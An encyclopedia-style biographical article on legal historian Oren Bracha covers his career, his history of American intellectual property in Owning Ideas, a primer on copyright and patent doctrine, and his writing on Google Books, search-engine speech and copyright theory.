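# Oren Bracha, historian and theorist of intellectual property at the University of Texas

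## Education, academic posts and teaching

Oren Bracha is a legal historian and a scholar of intellectual property, the law that gives people exclusive rights in inventions, texts, images and other products of the mind. He holds the William C. Conner Chair in Law at the University of Texas at Austin. His best-known book, *Owning Ideas* (2016), is a history of how Americans came to treat ideas as property between 1790 and 1909. A reviewer in Fordham IPLJ (2018) pointed out that this history matters to lawyers as well as historians, because the US Supreme Court relies on historical practice in deciding intellectual property cases. Bracha's finding that today's basic principles stayed unsettled for much of the nineteenth century therefore bears on current disputes. In articles published since the book, he argues that merely copying works to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model falls outside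 copyright.

### From Tel Aviv to Texas

Bracha received his first law degree from Tel Aviv University in 1998, according to the University of Texas catalogue. He was already writing legal history, though not yet about intellectual property. The earliest publication listed on his faculty page, Texas Law's *Oren Bracha*, is a 1998 article in Hebrew on the law, the Israeli Supreme Court and the "infiltrators" of 1948 to 1954. This was the official word for people, most of them Palestinian refugees, who crossed into the new state without permission.

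Bracha clerked (worked as a judge's legal assistant) for Judge Esther Kovo at the District Court of Tel Aviv and for Chief Justice Aharon Barak at the Supreme Court of Israel. Texas Law lists both clerkships without dates. Barak is a leading advocate of purposive interpretation, the view that judges should read a legal text according to its purpose. Bracha's essay "Pointless IP" takes a similar approach to intellectual property, but he does not connect the two when he talks about his training.

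Bracha then went to Harvard Law School. His master's thesis there, from 2000, was on American corporate theory in the twentieth century. His dissertation for the SJD (Doctor of Juridical Science), Harvard's research doctorate in law, was titled *Owning Ideas: A History of Anglo-American Intellectual Property*. His 2016 book has the same main title but a narrower, American subject. According to Texas Law, he also worked on several teaching and research projects at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society (now the Berkman Klein Center) before moving to Texas, but it doesn't give dates or name the projects.

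Bracha joined the Texas faculty in 2004 and has stayed there ever since. His dissertation is from 2005, so he seems to have started the job before he finished the doctorate. The university's pages give no year for his appointment to the Conner Chair. When he spoke at a faculty lunch in March 2026, Texas Law's *Drawing Board Luncheon* (2026) listed him as also holding the Locke Lord LLP Faculty Fellowship.

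In *Meet Oren Bracha*, a Texas Law interview from December 2025, Bracha described how his interests formed. Early in law school he took a legal history seminar and found it engaging. In his second year the general property course introduced him to intangible property, and he was puzzled by the idea that someone could own a thing with no physical existence. During his clerkship at the District Court, he worked on some interesting patent cases. He combined these interests when he decided to write about the history of intellectual property, a subject on which he recalls there being relatively little work, especially for the United States. The account is tidy and omits the thesis on corporations, but it fits the publication record, in which history comes first and intellectual property second.

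In the same interview he defines intellectual property as "the application of capitalism to the realm of information". By that definition, the field is only about 300 to 400 years old. The definition ties these rights to a particular economic order, whereas others would start from a timeless claim that authors and inventors have on what they make.

### Courses and the Equality Seminar

Texas Law lists the courses Bracha taught from fall 2007 to spring 2025. Copyright, in basic and advanced versions, appears twelve times, contracts eleven and the introduction to intellectual property ten. He began teaching contracts in fall 2012, and it has since become a large part of his teaching. This matches his wider interest in private law, which governs dealings between individuals and includes contract and property law. Silicon Flatirons, the technology law centre at the University of Colorado, lists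 private law theory among his fields in its short biography, *Oren Bracha*.

Bracha's introductory course on intellectual property surveys copyright, patent and trademark along with their economic and philosophical justifications, according to Texas Law's *Intellectual Property, Introduction*. His copyright course emphasizes new technologies, including the internet. Between 2011 and 2020 he also taught a seminar on theories of intellectual property, in which students compared economic analysis with natural rights, democratic theory and distributive justice. Although he is known as a historian of intellectual property, none of his listed courses has that history as its title. The closest is a seminar on American legal history, taught in 2009 and 2010, which covered the period from the early nineteenth century to the arrival of legal realism, the movement that judged legal rules by their effects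 in society more than by their logical form. Texas Law describes its readings as contrasting competing methods of writing legal history.

The Equality Seminar replaced the theory seminar in spring 2021, and he was still teaching it in spring 2026. It covers equality in the liberal tradition of political philosophy, which is built around individual rights and the equal standing of persons. Texas Law describes the legal side of the course as mainly about private law, though an American law student would probably expect constitutional cases from the title. Students spend about a third of the semester on difficult philosophical texts and another third on how legal scholars turn moral and political ideals into concrete terms. They spend the rest on their own research papers, which decide most of the grade.

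Bracha expects most people to agree that treating others as equals is very important, and the seminar is about what that commitment requires. He thinks liberal political philosophy does not go far enough in explaining or reducing social inequality. He gives the example of disability, arguing that if accommodation for disabled people is a matter of "discrimination", then the law is only meant to stop people from treating a group as inferior or with hostility, whether openly (disparate treatment) or covertly (disparate impact). That reasoning can justify a ban on badly motivated conduct, or measures that benefit everybody, but it gives little support to measures that burden some people for the sake of others. Many US lawyers would object to his account of disparate impact. A plaintiff in such a case normally has to show an unequal effect but need not prove a motive, so preventing covert hostility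 is at most one theory of what the doctrine is for.

He has also addressed the theme in contract law. In a notice titled *Contract Law* (2026), the American Constitution Society, a network of progressive lawyers, announced that he would speak at the law school on how modern contract law worsens racial and economic inequities and what people could do about it.

Bracha told Texas Law that teaching helps his research mostly before class, when he is preparing his notes and working out how to convey a topic to other people. He runs into the puzzles that start scholarly projects during this preparation. His scholarship, in turn, keeps him from teaching "black-letter law", rules treated only as material for technical manipulation. He often tells students what a rule's makers designed it to do and which human interests it serves. He said that research was the main attraction when he began and that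 he came to love teaching later.

In the interview, he said of his work on copyright and AI that he had "had enough of that for now". He was going back to basic questions, such as what makes a work original and what it means to infringe.

### The basic law, through one novel

Suppose a novelist who trained as an engineer publishes a book about a lighthouse keeper who builds a new kind of lamp and falls in love with a smuggler whose boat the lamp exposes. She describes the lamp so exactly that a reader could build one.

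Patent law governs the lamp. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally until twenty years after the application. To get one, the novelist would have to convince an examiner that her lamp is useful, new and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. She could then enforce the patent even against a rival who came up with the same design independently.

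Copyright governs the text, and it is easier to get. It arises automatically once she has written the words down, provided the work is her own and shows a small amount of creativity. It lasts for her life plus seventy years. But it is only a right against copying, and a stranger who somehow wrote the same page without ever having seen hers would infringe nothing. (Trademark law, the remaining field in Bracha's introductory course, covers signs that tell buyers where goods come from, such as the publisher's logo on the spine.)

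The novelist's copyright does not cover the lamp, because copyright protects how an author expresses something, not the ideas, facts or methods in it. Lawyers call this the idea/expression distinction. The Supreme Court applied it to methods in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Charles Selden had written a book explaining a bookkeeping system, and the holder of his copyright sued a man who sold account books arranged on a similar plan. The Court held that copyright in the book gave no exclusive right to the system. Congress later wrote the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act of 1976. So anyone may build the novelist's lamp, unless she has patented it, and anyone may write another love story about a keeper and a smuggler.

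The hard cases lie between that bare premise and her actual sentences. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), the appeals judge Learned Hand pointed out that a reader can summarise any story in increasingly general terms. A reader could reduce this novel to a scene-by-scene outline, then a paragraph of plot, then "a keeper loves a smuggler". At some point the summary stops describing protected expression and describes only an idea. Hand doubted that anyone could ever fix that point, and courts still decide it case by case.

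Lawyers also separate subject matter from scope. Subject matter is what a field of law covers, which for copyright is original expression. The lamp's design and the true facts about lighthouses in the novel are outside it, so people who use them need neither permission nor an excuse. Scope is how far protection of the subject matter extends, including which uses infringe and which the law excuses. The novelist's prose is protected, but a reader may read it ten times or recite it to a child at bedtime. Her exclusive rights cover only certain acts, chiefly copying the work, distributing copies, performing or displaying it in public, and making new works based on it. A film studio or a translator needs her licence because of the last of these, the derivative-work right, even though a Hebrew translation may not share any words with the English text.

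If she sues over a second novel, she has to prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied from her book. If he denies copying, she can show that he had access to her book and that both books contain, for example, the same misspelt name for a reef. She must also show substantial similarity, meaning that he took enough protected expression to infringe. She loses if he took only the premise and the lamp. But expression in a novel includes more than the exact words, so she may well win if he followed her plot chapter by chapter, with the same turns and characters, and changed only the wording. Courts disagree about how to compare the books, particularly about how carefully to filter out unprotected material first.

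Proof of all this establishes prima facie infringement, meaning that the conduct infringes unless a defence excuses it. The most important defence in the United States is fair use. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, courts must consider four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and its importance, and the effect on the market for the original. A critic who quotes three paragraphs of the novel in a review has a strong case on most of these factors, while a magazine that prints the climax just before publication has a weak one, even if the passage is short. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had used about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs.

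It is hard to predict how courts will weigh the factors, and the Supreme Court has changed the emphasis over time. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), it held that new meaning or expression alone is not enough to tip the first factor towards the defendant, particularly where the new use is commercial and shares the original's purpose.

Bracha argues that AI training lies outside copyright's subject matter or scope. If so, there is no prima facie infringement, and the defendant does not have to justify the copying. A defendant who relies on fair use, by contrast, carries the burden of proof and must justify the copying factor by factor.

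## The history of American intellectual property and "Owning Ideas"

Patents and copyrights began as favours from a king or legislature, which gave one printer the exclusive right to print a certain book, or one manufacturer the exclusive right to practise a certain trade. In his historical work, Bracha examines how these favours turned into ownership of intangible things. His SJD dissertation, *Owning Ideas* (2005), follows the change in England and then in America. He returned to parts of the subject in *Geniuses and Owners* (2009), an essay on inventors, and *Early American Printing Privileges* (2010). The 2016 book concentrates on the United States between 1790 and 1909.

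Most of the dissertation is about legal doctrines, categories and habits of argument, a focus Bracha defends in the last chapter. He argues that lawyers worked out the idea of owning intangibles in more detail than anyone else, and that law has a "relative autonomy", meaning that other forces shape it and it also shapes them. In his model, technology, economy, ideology, politics and intellectual property law all influence one another, and he won't name any of them as the ultimate cause. The printing press, for example, made English publishers want exclusive rights, but royal power and guild politics determined who could own a press and what form the rights took. It is hard to imagine evidence that would refute such a flexible model, but Bracha defends it only as a useful way to sort out a complicated reality, and he calls the chapter a first step.

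### Privileges and the literary property debate

In the older system, a privilege was a deal in which a person offered the public some benefit and petitioned the sovereign for a reward. The sovereign could refuse, or could agree on terms specific to that case. Bracha contrasts this with a system of general rights, in which the law sets the criteria in advance and anyone who meets them can demand the standard entitlement in court.

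English publishing relied on two kinds of privilege. The Crown issued printing patents for particular books, mostly to printers and publishers. The Stationers' Company, the guild that dominated the London book trade, let its members register exclusive rights to print particular titles. Authors could not register these rights, although trade customs came to give them some claim to payment.

The Statute of Anne (1710), the first general copyright act, gave authors copyright for a limited number of years. Publishers had campaigned for a new law and had learned to invoke authors in their arguments. When the statutory terms started to expire in the 1730s, they went to court to establish a perpetual right under the common law, the law that judges make. This dispute, known as the literary property debate, lasted about three decades. Since the publishers had bought their rights from authors, they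 wanted the author's claim to be as strong as possible. One pamphleteer, William Enfield, argued in 1774 that labour creates a natural right of property, that literary compositions come from labour, and that authors therefore own them.

Defenders of perpetual copyright had to explain why it would not keep knowledge from the public. Justice Willes answered in *Millar v. Taylor* (1769) that everyone was free to use all the knowledge in a book, and that the owner controlled only the printing of copies. The publishers won that case, but the House of Lords rejected perpetual copyright in *Donaldson v. Beckett* (1774).

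In *The Ideology of Authorship Revisited* (2008), a Yale Law Journal article, Bracha points out that assurances like Willes's mainly served at the time to answer critics who doubted that anyone could own an intangible at all. A fixed sequence of words looked more like a thing than an idea did. The promise of free knowledge was also easy to make while copyright only stopped people from reprinting.

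After independence, American authors took up the language of the debate. The poet Joel Barlow told Congress in 1783 that nothing belonged to a person more than the products of "his own creative imagination", and almost every state soon passed a copyright statute that mixed natural rights with public benefit. Yet the federal Copyright Act of 1790 gave authors only the right to print, reprint, publish and sell a map, chart or book. Bracha describes this as the old publisher's privilege presented as authors' property rights.

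### The author and the rule

Literary and legal scholars such as Martha Woodmansee, Mark Rose and Peter Jaszi had linked modern copyright to romantic authorship, the idea of the author as a lone individual who creates something wholly new. Rose thought that the essentials of Anglo-American copyright law were in place by 1774. The law professor Mark Lemley replied that an eighteenth-century ideal could hardly explain a law so favourable to corporations. Bracha thinks each side is partly right but that both overlook the crucial period, the nineteenth century. American judges and legislators did bring the romantic ideal of authorship into copyright doctrine, mostly after 1820, but they changed it so much that the rules often contradict the original ideal. The article shows this for originality, the "work" and ownership by employers.

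#### Originality

The 1790 Act did not require originality. The requirement appeared in the late 1820s, when defendants in infringement suits began looking for ways to invalidate the plaintiff's copyright. Some judges took the requirement seriously. In *Clayton v. Stone* (1829), the court refused to protect a list of market prices because it was a product of "mere industry", unconnected with learning. *Jollie v. Jaques* (1850) concerned a polka adapted from a German tune. Justice Samuel Nelson said that composing the original tune took genius, whereas a "mere mechanic in music" could adapt it.

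Justice Joseph Story required little originality for copyright. In *Emerson v. Davies* (1845), he wrote that every book borrows, and that even Shakespeare and Milton had gathered much from the knowledge of their day. He also considered it irrelevant whether the plaintiff's book was better or worse than others, because the public would decide by using it or leaving it alone. His approach prevailed, and by 1903, in *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing*, the Supreme Court was protecting circus posters. But while judges were requiring less and less originality, they were also making it a constitutional principle. In the *Trade-mark Cases* (1879), the Supreme Court struck down the first federal trademark statute partly because it protected marks that needed no originality.

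In Bracha's account, commercial interests partly explain why judges did not set a demanding test of merit for copyright. Such a test would have threatened the publishers of textbooks, which made up 30 to 40 per cent of the books published in the United States in 1860, and the later sellers of dime novels, photographs and advertisements. However, a large reprint industry had the opposite interest. Of 733 works published in 1853, 278 were reprints of British books, which American law did not protect. Bracha therefore looks for changes in belief that helped the opponents of a demanding test. From the 1830s Americans increasingly saw it as corrupt for government to pick out deserving individuals for special privileges. They also came to equate a thing's value with its price, and judges later in the century preferred to present themselves as neutral technicians. Judges who held these views would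 not want to assess the merit of books.

Bracha argues that the courts kept originality because copyright's whole justification depended on it, and that lawyers therefore praised it more loudly as the gap between ideal and rule grew. He has less evidence for this than for the rest of his argument. The judges said openly that they were leaving judgments of value to the market (one court in 1894 proposed a "box-office value" test), but none admitted to covering up a gap. Another, plainer explanation is that the Constitution lets Congress protect the "Writings" of "Authors", and a court that had to decide whether a trademark qualified could hardly avoid saying what those words required.

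#### The work, and *Stowe v. Thomas*

Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* sold 300,000 copies in the year after it came out in 1852. F. W. Thomas, who published a German-language newspaper in Philadelphia, printed a German translation without her permission, although she had arranged for one of her own. She sued him in the federal circuit court. To win, she had to persuade the judge that a translation was the same work as her novel, even though the words were different.

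Justice Robert Grier ruled against Harriet Beecher Stowe in 1853. He reasoned that an author cannot own her ideas in the abstract, only the language in which she expresses them, and that copyright is the exclusive right to make copies of "that particular combination of characters". Thomas's German translation did not contain that combination, so it was not a copy. Grier accepted that the same reasoning left playwrights and imitators free to use the character of Uncle Tom.

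Grier was applying traditional law. English judges had treated translations and honest abridgments as new works, and had asked only whether the defendant had changed the text to disguise a reprint. But legal writers were already turning against this approach. In an 1847 treatise, George Ticknor Curtis argued that the author was entitled to all the profits a book could produce "in any form". Eaton Drone criticised the Stowe decision in a separate subsection of his 1879 treatise. A translator "creates nothing", he wrote, and only puts another person's creation in a new dress. By then Congress had overturned Grier's result with an 1870 statute that covered translations and stage versions.

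Bracha considers the new reasoning circular. If copyright protects a book's profits, every new market is a reason to define the work more broadly. Once the work is defined as an essence that survives any change of form, every new market seems to have always belonged to the author. Publishers had a financial interest in this reasoning, especially once there were bestsellers to exploit.

Fair use was part of the same expansion. Before Story's decision in *Folsom v. Marsh* (1841), a use that fell short of near-verbatim copying was generally lawful. Afterwards any substantial borrowing might infringe, and courts had to weigh how much the defendant took, how valuable that material was and what each work was for. On Bracha's reading, the doctrine that users now rely on for protection therefore began by reducing their freedom to borrow. Six years later Justice John McLean had to decide a suit over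 an abridgment of one of Story's own treatises. He accepted that precedent required him to treat an honest abridgment as lawful, but confessed to "great anxiety and embarrassment". Earlier judges had counted an abridgment's usefulness to readers in its favour, but McLean saw that usefulness as the problem because a satisfied reader might not buy the original.

As copyright expanded, courts insisted more firmly that ideas were free. *Baker v. Selden*, the bookkeeping case, dates from the same year as Drone's treatise. Bracha argues that the idea/expression distinction calmed anxiety in a country that regarded the free flow of knowledge as a condition of self-government. Willes had made a similar promise in 1769, when he was describing a right that stopped only reprinting. Late nineteenth-century judges made it about a right that also covered translations and stage adaptations. The distinction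 also limited copyright in practice, since Selden's side lost.

#### Work for hire

Early American copyright law came close to the ideal that creators own their work, even when someone else paid for it. In 1821 the publisher Binns sued over an ornamented print of the Declaration of Independence. He had paid craftsmen four thousand dollars to design, draw and engrave it, but he lost because the design was theirs. In *Pierpont v. Fowle* (1846) a court refused to let an employer claim the renewal term of a writer's copyright, and complained of patrons who "fatten on the labors of genius".

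Bracha warns against overstating the importance of these cases, since any copyright law presented as being for authors will at least make them the first owners. The cases also don't show who held the rights in practice. "Proprietors" made 46.6 per cent of the registrations in the system's first decade, though many of them had probably bought the right from the author.

From the 1860s, judges began to find that an employee had implicitly agreed to give up the copyright. This let them transfer ownership to the employer while still appearing to respect the author's choice. The fiction grew harder to maintain as firms employed whole teams to produce dictionaries, catalogues and lithographs. In a 1902 case, a defendant argued that a corporation was incapable of intellectual labour and "incapable of begetting children". The court answered that the employees had supplied the intellectual labour,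 and it upheld the corporation's copyright.

Congress completed the change in the Copyright Act of 1909 by defining "author" to include an employer in the case of works made for hire. The definition addressed the drafters' worry that the Constitution allowed rights only for authors and those who acquired rights from them. When an early draft came up for discussion, the spokesman for the authors' league objected to calling an employer an author, but not to the employer owning the work.

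Bracha calls the resulting mixture a "motivated mystification". A copyright lawyer can defend her client's thin originality by saying that all creation borrows, then treat the other side's adaptation as merely derivative, without noticing a conflict. Bracha doesn't mean that such lawyers are fooled. The mystification is motivated in that its contradictions tend to benefit publishers and employers, though he acknowledges that they don't always. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court used originality to deny protection to telephone listings, a costly result for companies that sell databases.

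### From the article to the book

*Owning Ideas* adds patents to this account and applies one thesis to both fields. According to the publisher's description, the modern notion of owning ideas arose when the corporate liberalism of the late nineteenth century transformed the possessive individualism of the eighteenth. Possessive individualism is the belief that people own themselves and therefore whatever their labour produces. Corporate liberalism extended the legal standing of such individuals to large business corporations.

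*Owning Ideas* has five chapters. Chapter 1 covers the origins of the American regime, when general federal statutes replaced one-off grants. Chapter 2 is called "The rise and fall of authorship-based copyright". That title fits the part of Bracha's 2008 argument about ownership rules better than it fits the rest, in which he denied that copyright had ever had a golden age of authorship. Chapter 3 is about the intellectual work as the object of ownership. The last two chapters, "Inventors' rights" and "Owning inventions", are about patents.

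Patents moved from privilege to right more slowly than copyrights did, as Bracha showed in the dissertation. Under the Patent Act of 1790, an inventor applied to members of the cabinet, who could grant a patent if they thought the invention useful and important enough. Bracha regards this as the old discretionary bargain with a new grantor. In 1793 Congress replaced this system with registration, under which officials no longer judged the invention and only a court could decide whether a patent was valid. The older view of patents as privileges persisted until 1836, when Congress set up a Patent Office whose examiners tested every application against general criteria. An inventor whose application met those criteria was then entitled to a patent.

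What an inventor owned also changed. A patent on a machine might cover only that machine, or it might cover an idea that many different machines could embody. The Supreme Court took the broader view in *Winans v. Denmead*, which it heard in the same year as Stowe's suit. Ross Winans had patented a railway coal car with a conical body, which spread the weight of the load evenly. His rivals built cars with eight flat sides. The Court held, by five votes to four, that these cars could still infringe his patent because courts should look past an invention's form to its substance, an approach much like the one Stowe had sought without success.

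Patent law has never had an equivalent of the work-for-hire rule. The inventor is the first owner, and the employer normally acquires the patent by contract, so the corporation owns the patent without being recognized as the inventor.

Copyright and patent law also came to differ in how much they demand of a creator. In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), a year after the polka case, Justice Nelson held that a patentable invention needs more than the skill of an "ordinary mechanic". Bracha notes how closely the two opinions match. Nelson's test died out in copyright but developed into today's requirement in patent law that an invention not be obvious. Part of Bracha's explanation does not easily account for this difference. If distrust of government favours and faith in the market stopped judges from assessing books, they should also have had some effect on the assessment of machines. The difference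 may be due to the two fields' differing economic interests, which Bracha acknowledges.

### What readers praised and disputed

Mark Rose, whose chronology Bracha had challenged in 2008, predicted that the book would "quickly become a classic". Lionel Bently, a Cambridge historian of intellectual property, called it the first sophisticated account of how the basic assumptions of modern American intellectual property law developed. Legal History Blog's *Bracha on "The Intellectual Origins of American Intellectual Property, 1790–1909"* (2016) reprinted both comments, which are advance praise of the kind publishers collect to sell books.

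Shaoul Sussman, a law student who reviewed "Owning Ideas" for Fordham IPLJ, liked its treatment of Story's decisions and of the way doctrines such as fair use changed with technology and economic beliefs. But he complained that Bracha mentions the patents granted by individual states several times without explaining why or how they ended. The omission matters because state patents were privileges of the old kind, and their disappearance would have been a good test of the book's argument about changing ideas of government.

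A deeper disagreement concerns the word "privilege". In *Who Cares What Thomas Jefferson Thought About Patents*, the patent scholar Adam Mossoff disputes the conventional view that American patents began as special monopoly grants with no basis in natural rights. He argues that "privilege" could then mean a civil right securing a natural right. His article predates Bracha's book but bears on Bracha's starting point. Bracha had already acknowledged in his dissertation that people spoke of property and just reward when asking for privileges. His test is whether an applicant could compel the government to grant one, and by that test the early grants were discretionary, regardless of what people called them. Mossoff's evidence is stronger on what people thought a patent was for.

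### A history of capitalism

In *The History of Intellectual Property as the History of Capitalism* (2020), Bracha criticises courts and many law professors for practising what he calls origin history, the search for the true meaning of a rule at one privileged moment in the past. For example, a scholar might study what English courts of equity did in 1789 to decide when a judge today should order a patent infringer to stop. Bracha objects that this approach assumes the rule stayed the same, or at least largely ignores how it changed, and so cannot explain the rule. It cannot justify the rule either, because the age of a practice is not a reason to keep it.

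Bracha prefers the approach of the "new history of capitalism", which took root in American history departments over the previous two decades. Historians had already connected capitalism with intellectual property. Michael Zakim, for example, argued in *Intellectual Property in the Age of Capital* (2011) that the rise of capitalism transformed the legal and social character of intellectual property. But Bracha thinks that many historians of capitalism overemphasize contingency, the idea that things could easily have turned out otherwise. If capitalism is whatever political struggles and accidents happened to produce, a historian can describe it but can't use it to explain anything. Bracha treats it as a definite set of social relations, in which people produce things as commodities and deal with one another mainly through markets.

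Bracha argues that intellectual property suits this approach because it shows the market expanding to include information, a very unusual commodity, and because capitalism came to depend on intellectual property rights as it developed. It is also a field where people sometimes notice and challenge assumptions that a market society usually takes for granted.

This is a change of emphasis from the dissertation, where he called the modern forms of patent and copyright "contingent" and refused to rank their causes. He now treats the market as the framework for the other causes. This explains the expansion of the work well, since lawyers argued explicitly from lost profits, but it is less successful with some of the details he uncovered. Capitalism can explain why publishers wanted to own what their employees wrote, but the 1909 Act calls a corporation an "author" because its drafters were worried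 about the Constitution's use of that word.

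## Copyright theory, search engines and the purpose of the law

Bracha wrote about contemporary law alongside his historical work. The nineteenth-century judges he studied had to decide what owning a book meant once translations and stage versions became profitable. In the 2000s, Google raised a similar question by making the text of whole libraries searchable.

### Google's book scanning

Google began scanning the collections of large research libraries in 2004, including many books still under copyright. According to Center for Art Law's *Read It Again, Sam*, Google showed searchers the whole book if its copyright had expired. Otherwise it showed a "snippet" of a few lines around the search term, with directions for buying or borrowing the book. Publishers of books in print could allow Google to show more. Google did not ask permission before scanning, so copyright owners who objected had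 to opt out.

The Authors Guild and the publishers' association sued. Normally, nobody may copy a protected book until the copyright owner agrees. The media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan, whom the writer Julian Sanchez quotes, thought Google's plan would have turned the copyright system "on its head".

In his 2007 article "Standing Copyright Law on Its Head?", whose subtitle refers to "the Many Faces of Property", Bracha questioned the charge that Google's opt-out book scanning inverted copyright law. The charge assumes that property has only one proper form, in which an owner's silence always means no. If property can take other forms, the law can choose whether users must ask permission or owners must object, and the choice should depend on the consequences. Under a permission-first rule, a digital library loses every old book whose owner nobody can find, including those whose owners wouldn't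 have minded. An opt-out rule saves those books but requires authors to monitor every company that might scan their work. The courts never had to choose a general default, because in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Google's scanning and snippets were fair use.

### Regulating search engines

Search engines also determine which websites people find. Pasquale and Bracha (2007), in *Federal Search Commission?*, asked whether the law should regulate search engines as it regulates cable networks or phone books. They argued for some regulation of a search engine's power to manipulate its results. They doubted that competition would prevent abuse, since users can hardly punish a search engine for hiding pages they never learn about. Bracha wrote the article with Frank Pasquale, then a law professor at Seton Hall, and the Cornell Law Review published it in 2008.

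The law professor Eric Goldman strongly disagreed. Goldman (2007), in *Bracha Responds re. Search Engine Regulation*, complained that the article focused on search engines that deliberately suppress a particular site for illegitimate reasons, but offered little evidence that this happened. The objection was fair because the article proposed a new regulatory scheme, though outsiders cannot easily collect such evidence while rankings are secret.

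### Are search rankings speech?

Any such regulation must comply with the First Amendment, which bars the US government from abridging freedom of speech. If a ranking is the search engine's own speech, a law regulating rankings resembles a law controlling what a newspaper prints.

*First Amendment Protections for Search Engine Search Results* (Volokh and Falk 2012), a white paper written for Google, makes the best-known case for protection. Newspapers print material their staff did not write, such as wire stories and television listings, and the Constitution protects the editors' choice of what to include. A search engine likewise selects and arranges other people's material according to a judgment about what its users will find valuable. Its engineers make that judgment in advance and build it into an algorithm, but it is still theirs. Protection also does not depend on fairness to competitors.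 A newspaper may print its own television listings even if this hurts a listings magazine, so a search engine may put its own restaurant reviews above a rival's. In practice, a regulator who wants to correct a biased ranking also needs some view of the right one, and few people would want officials deciding which political sites come first.

Bracha (2014), in *The Folklore of Informationalism*, first distinguishes the people whose speech is at stake. If the government ordered a search engine to drop a critic's website, the order would restrict the critic's speech and the public's access to it. Courts should examine such an order strictly, and can do so without treating the search engine as a speaker.

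The white paper goes further by claiming that the search engine has a right of its own as an editor or speaker, which the company could use against a law meant to protect websites and users from it. Bracha finds the legal basis for this uncertain. Some recent Supreme Court decisions might support it (in 2011, for example, the Court described creating and disseminating information as speech), but he argues that nobody had thought through how far the theory would reach. A lot of ordinary business consists of passing on information, and protecting all of it as speech would threaten much economic regulation.

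He then asks why a society protects speech. The usual answers are that speech serves self-government, the search for truth or individual autonomy. Bracha looks at what people do with search engines and concludes that none of these established theories clearly supports protecting the rankings. Someone who searches for flu symptoms wants to reach a useful page and has little interest in Google's opinions about flu. Finally, he argues that courts could use existing doctrines to deny protection.

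A federal court in New York considered the question the same year. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com*, pro-democracy activists alleged that China's dominant search engine had removed their writings from its US results at the Chinese government's request, the kind of suppression Goldman had wanted evidence of. The court dismissed the suit, so the allegation never went to trial. According to Blackman (2014), Judge Jesse Furman drew on both Bracha and Pasquale's article and the white paper but found the white paper more convincing. Nicol (2014), in *Baidu's Political Censorship is Protected by First Amendment, but Raises Broader Issues*, called Furman's opinion the most thorough and persuasive yet on search-engine bias.

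Bracha's approach has some academic support. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Heather Whitney criticises the comparison with editors as too abstract and argues that courts should reason from theories of free speech instead. The Supreme Court, however, has moved closer to the white paper's position. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's curation of social media feeds under its own content standards as expressive activity. It did not decide whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour, so Bracha's argument could still apply there, though its scope is narrower than in 2014.

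The 2014 article discusses search rankings as one kind of machine-generated speech. Bracha does not appear to have applied its argument to the output of generative AI, and his work on AI is about copyright.

### A pasture and a poem

Bracha developed his general theory of copyright largely with Talha Syed, a legal theorist at Berkeley. They published two articles together in 2014. In "Beyond the Incentive-Access Paradigm?", they criticise an attempt by some scholars to revise the standard economic trade-off, in which stronger copyright encourages people to create works but makes existing ones harder to get. These scholars pointed out that works are partial substitutes, as one thriller is for another. They argued that if anyone may write a sequel, several people will race to produce much the same book, and that a broad right for the original author prevents this waste.

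"Beyond Efficiency" turns to theories that judge copyright by its consequences, but not only by its effect on total wealth. A market, for instance, gives access to those who can pay, and ability to pay often reflects an unjust distribution of income. Creators may also deserve fair compensation even when they would have worked for less. *A Law and Political Economy of Intellectual Property* (2025) returns to the relation between explaining intellectual property and evaluating it.

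*Give Us Back Our Tragedy* (Bracha 2018) builds on the idea of a nonrival good, which one person can use without leaving less for others. The "tragedy" is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each bears only a small part of the damage.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture. One more sheep would earn its owner $10, but it would thin the grass and cost each herder $2. The owner gains $8 overall and adds the sheep, although the group as a whole loses $10. The others reason the same way until the grass is gone. Somebody has to limit the grazing, whether through private property, regulation or village custom.

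Keeping a sheep off a shared pasture protects the other herders, but an eleventh reader of an online poem takes nothing from the first ten, so there is no overuse to prevent. If the poet charges $5, a reader who values the poem at $3 goes without it, and nobody gains from his absence. Bracha concludes that once a work exists, property rights in it do only harm as a way of managing its use.

Property can still help get the poem written. If the poet needs $200 to take the time off and anyone can copy her poem for free, she may never write it. Copyright lets her charge readers and recover the money. But a $200 grant would also pay her, and everyone could then read the poem. Grants have drawbacks too, since somebody has to choose the poets, and Bracha does not claim that they always work better. He argues that copyright needs more justification than property in land. Its supporters must show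 that the poet needs help, that other kinds of help would be worse, and that the right is no broader than its purpose requires.

Bracha and Syed argued in 2014 that creators struggle to recover their costs because information is hard to fence off, not because it is nonrival (one person's use leaves no less for others). Economists often blame both features for information's "public goods problem". But the maker of a video with unbreakable copy protection can easily charge for it, even though the video is nonrival. An open pasture is rival, and still nobody will pay to replant it if the neighbours' sheep will eat the new grass. Treating nonrivalry as part of the problem hides the fact that it is the great advantage of information. Bracha lists his own 2007 article on Google among the works that made this mistake.

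He also rejects the common view that an owner should ideally capture the full value of a work. Once a poet expects to earn enough to make writing worthwhile, further income is not needed to get the poem written. Collecting it may shut out more readers, and large profits can lead people to waste resources competing for them. Easy licensing does not change this, because a licence only partly undoes a restriction that the property right created.

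Several scholars have argued that information can suffer a tragedy of the commons. Edmund Kitch argued in 1977 that a patent owner can coordinate the development of an invention and prevent rivals from duplicating each other's work. Others make the same argument about improvements and sequels. Bracha replies that these are problems of production, not rivalry in use. A third argument is that people may tire of *Star Wars* characters who appear on every T-shirt, or find that an obscene parody has spoiled Disney's characters for them. Bracha accepts that this would be rivalry in use but considers the argument weak, both on the evidence and as a reason for restricting expression.

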